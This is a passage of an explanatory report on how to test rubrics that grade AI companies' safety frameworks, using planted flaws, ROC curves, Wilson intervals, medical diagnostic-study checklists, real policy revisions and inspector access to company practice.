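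*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark for engineering reasoning, uses a stricter rule. It counts a planted defect as detected only if the judge flags the altered step but not the original step. The framework test could likewise require the score to fall for the copy with deleted content and stay the same for the reworded copy.

Raters can also lower the right score for the wrong reason. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a language-model reviewer that rejected 46 planted defects. The researchers had another model read the reviewer's stated reasons, and 44 of the 46 named the planted defect. The same check could be done here because SaferAI's scores come with reasons.

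Deleting a commitment from a document should lower the score on the matching criterion and leave the other scores unchanged. If deleting the promise of outside audits also lowers the score for computer security, raters may be letting a general impression of the document influence every score. Padding the document should not change any scores. A rise suggests that raters reward length, while a fall suggests that they lost track of commitments in the extra text.

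Evaluators should report results for deleted and softened commitments separately, because one kind may be much easier to find. *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020) tested inspectors on software requirements with planted flaws. Using the paper's method, they found 92.4% of the omissions but only 45.2% of the ambiguities. With an older method, they found 32.2% of the omissions and 29.5% of the ambiguities. The new method improved detection of omissions far more than detection of ambiguities, and a framework rubric could likewise help more with deleted commitments than with softened ones.

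### Reading the ROC curve

The 15-point rule gives one sensitivity and one false-alarm rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how the two change as the pass mark moves. Suppose raters give the matching criterion scores of 75, 75, 50, 50 and 25 on five sound copies, and 50, 25, 25, 10 and 0 on five flawed ones:

| Flag copies scoring | Flawed copies flagged | Sound copies flagged |
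|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 10 or less | 40% | 0% |
| 25 or less | 80% | 20% |
| 50 or less | 100% | 60% |
| 75 or less | 100% | 100% |

Plotting the second column against the third, starting from zero, gives the curve. The area under it is 0.88, which is the chance that a randomly chosen sound copy outscores a randomly chosen flawed one, counting ties as half. Comparing every sound copy with every flawed one gives the same figure. The sound copy scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, ties in four, and scores lower in one, so the result is (20 + 2) ÷ 25 = 0.88.

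The curve helps separate skill from strictness. In the astrophysics study, each language model caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached it for review, and rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 defect-free changes. The three GPT models caught the most defects but also rejected the most defect-free changes, so strictness may explain part of their lead.

The researchers should base the curve on scores for the criterion that matches the lost commitment, not on total scores. Losing one commitment barely changes a framework's total, while the twelve companies' totals have a standard deviation of about 8 points. Even with perfect raters, a randomly chosen unaltered framework would have a higher total than one that had lost a commitment scored at 50% only about 53% of the time, assuming equal weights and normally distributed totals.

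The rubric by Alaga and colleagues would need a different set of copies. Its seven grades draw on 21 indicators, so one deletion might reasonably leave every grade unchanged. Copies with one, three and six flaws in the same area would show how many flaws it takes to lower the grade.

### How many planted flaws are enough

Suppose the raters detect 18 of the 20 planted flaws, or 90%. The usual textbook interval, 90% plus or minus 13 points, would extend above 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true detection rates are reasonably compatible with the result:

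Centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Half-width = z × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is the observed detection rate, n is the number of flaws, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If 18 of 20 flaws are detected, the centre is 0.836 and the half-width is 0.137, so the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The rubric might therefore miss anywhere from about 3% to 30% of such flaws.

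| Flaws detected | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |

Estimating the false-alarm rate takes as many cases as estimating the detection rate. If none of the 20 sound copies raised a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 16%. Estimates for each type of flaw are less certain because they rest on fewer cases. If the 18 detections were 10 of 10 deletions and 8 of 10 softened commitments, the intervals would be 72% to 100% and 49% to 94%, which overlap too much to show that deletions are easier to detect.

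Researchers can plant more flaws by making extra copies of each document. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents, for a total of 423. But flaws in the same document are not fully independent, since a badly organised framework makes all of its flaws harder to find. If 100 flaws came from ten documents and results within a document correlated at 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 53 independent flaws, so new documents help more than extra copies.

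### Borrowing the checks for medical tests

Medical researchers have two standard tools for studies like this. STARD is a list of what a study of a diagnostic test should report, with 30 items in its 2015 version. QUADAS-2, published in 2011, helps readers judge whether such a study is likely to be biased. Its four areas translate fairly directly:

| QUADAS-2 area | Question for a rubric test |
|---|---|
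| Patient selection | Do the documents resemble those that regulators will receive? |
| Index test | Did raters work without the answer key, and did the researchers set the pass mark in advance? |
| Reference standard | Is the key likely to be right, and did its writers work without seeing the scores? |
| Flow and timing | Did every copy get scored, and does the analysis include them all? |

The illustrated design does well on the second and third questions but badly on the first, because planted flaws may make a rubric look more accurate than it is. The fourth question matters if raters drop out, since those who struggle with long documents may be the most likely to leave.

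Researchers following STARD would explain how they chose the sample size, report how many copies they excluded and why, and include the full table of hits, misses and false alarms with confidence intervals. They would also say who paid for the study. Rubric writers who test their own rubric have an interest in the result, so an outside team should write the answer key.

### Real revisions as test cases

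Companies have revised their frameworks, so researchers can test a rubric on real alterations. xAI's February 2025 version committed the company to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but the August version said only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 named three internal councils that would review decisions, while version 3.0 mentioned an "appropriate governance function".

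Stelling and colleagues listed changes that weakened two companies' safety frameworks and lowered both companies' scores on the matching criteria. A good rubric should produce this result, but it is weak evidence that the rubric works, because the same team identified the changes and gave the scores, and does not describe any blinding. A fair test would also include changes that improved the frameworks, which the team did not list.

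According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, the 2026 rewrite, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally, but it also has sections on regular risk reports and outside review of them (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). A rubric should score version 3.0 lower than the first version on pausing, and may have good reason to score it higher on other items.

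Grades for whole frameworks can't show whether that happened. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the July 2026 edition graded five of the same companies' frameworks as follows:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Pause pledge weakened, according to the July edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Yes |
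| Meta | D+ | C− | Yes |
| xAI | D+ | D | Not mentioned |

Of the four companies that weakened their pledges, two got higher grades, one stayed level and one got a lower grade. These results don't necessarily count against the index, because some of the pledges may have changed before December and the companies also added new material. For example, the Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation and to models used inside the company. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", so the panel did notice the change, but an overall grade can rise despite it.

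A better test using real revisions would start with a panel that compares the old and new versions of each framework and labels each change as stronger, weaker or neutral, without seeing any scores. New raters would then score the versions without knowing which came first. If 20 independent changes moved a score, chance alone would move 15 or more of them in the direction the panel expected about 2% of the time. Researchers should run this test alongside the one with planted flaws, because the expected answers here depend on the panel's judgement.

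### From documents to practice

A rubric could pass all these tests and still reveal little about how a company behaves. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores record the presence of commitments and not their quality, and passing the tests would not change that. A company can score well for defining capability thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or for promising outside audits even if it then chooses auditors who lack expertise or independence.

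Companies may also fail to do what they wrote. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A rubric could also underrate a company that has strong internal practices but publishes very little about them. Stelling and colleagues think judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether safeguards work as intended.

The access inspectors need depends on the commitment. To check a promise to test models before using them, inspectors would need dated test records and a log of when each model went into use, including internal use. The dates would show whether testing came first. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI indicated that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. To check safeguards, inspectors would need to run their own tests on the live system. To check decisions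 to release a model, they would need the reports executives received, records of any objections, and private interviews with staff.

A pledge to pause is harder to check, because the situation that triggers it may never have arisen. Inspectors could ask to watch a drill in which staff respond to an invented test result above the threshold. NVIDIA already commits to regular safety drills in its framework.

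With this access, inspectors could choose ten criteria at random for each of twelve companies and judge the company's practice on each without seeing the rubric's scores. Comparing their 120 judgements with the scores would show whether higher document scores go with better practice. Judgements about the same company would be correlated, so the 120 would provide less information than 120 independent ones, but still more than twelve overall ratings.

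The inspectors would also need the right to publish their findings. All twelve companies scored 0% on the criterion for letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.
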